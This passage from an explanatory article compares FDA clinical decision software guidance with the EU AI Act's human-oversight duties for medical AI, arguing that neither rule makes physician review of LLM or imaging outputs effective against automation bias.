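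The FDA cites little evidence on automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the guidance cites a single paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The FDA's warning about single recommendations, which it has dropped, was also doubtful. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was the only diagnosis shown. This result is based on a few cases, but it is a reason not to assume that a list protects physicians from automation bias.

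The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring real review. The FDA recommends that the software identify the information it needs, describe how the developer tested it, and point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. For the breathless man, a note that the physiotherapy records were missing would follow that advice. The FDA also asks developers to avoid information overload and to put the most important facts first.

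The US rule requires that physicians be able to review a recommendation, which is more than requiring a reviewer's signature, but it doesn't require the review to be effective. The criterion doesn't call for evidence that physicians check the basis for a recommendation or catch errors when they do. The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Its guidance isn't binding, and developers can choose another approach that meets the law.

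The three tasks fall under different parts of these rules. Software that analyses images to detect a stroke or lung nodule is a device, no matter how carefully a physician reviews its output. Software that uses a radiologist's report to suggest follow-up options may be exempt. Draft replies to patients go to a clinician first. If a clinic let an LLM send medical advice unread, it would probably lose any exemption for that use, because the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device.

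### What the EU rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

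These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 (DQS, *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*), but this year's delay moved the date to 2 August 2028 (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*). AI medical devices keep their high-risk status, and their makers will have to comply with the AI Act as well as existing device law. There is some scope to exclude purely ancillary features whose failure wouldn't endanger health or safety, which might cover a tool that only tidies the wording of a letter. A tool that drafts medical advice is harder to call ancillary, but these rules cover it only if it counts as a medical device.

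Article 14 goes further than the US guidance because it requires effective oversight of the system in use. But its remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers aware of it, which gives little protection. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled the physicians despite their training in AI. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer could meet it on paper with a warning, an override button and a training module.

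As users of high-risk systems, hospitals will also have to inform staff about the requirements for human oversight, according to IBA's *AI based medical devices*. Article 26 of the Act requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time. A physician with 30 seconds for each draft could have the required training and authority and still be unable to open the record, unless regulators decide that "support" includes enough time for review.
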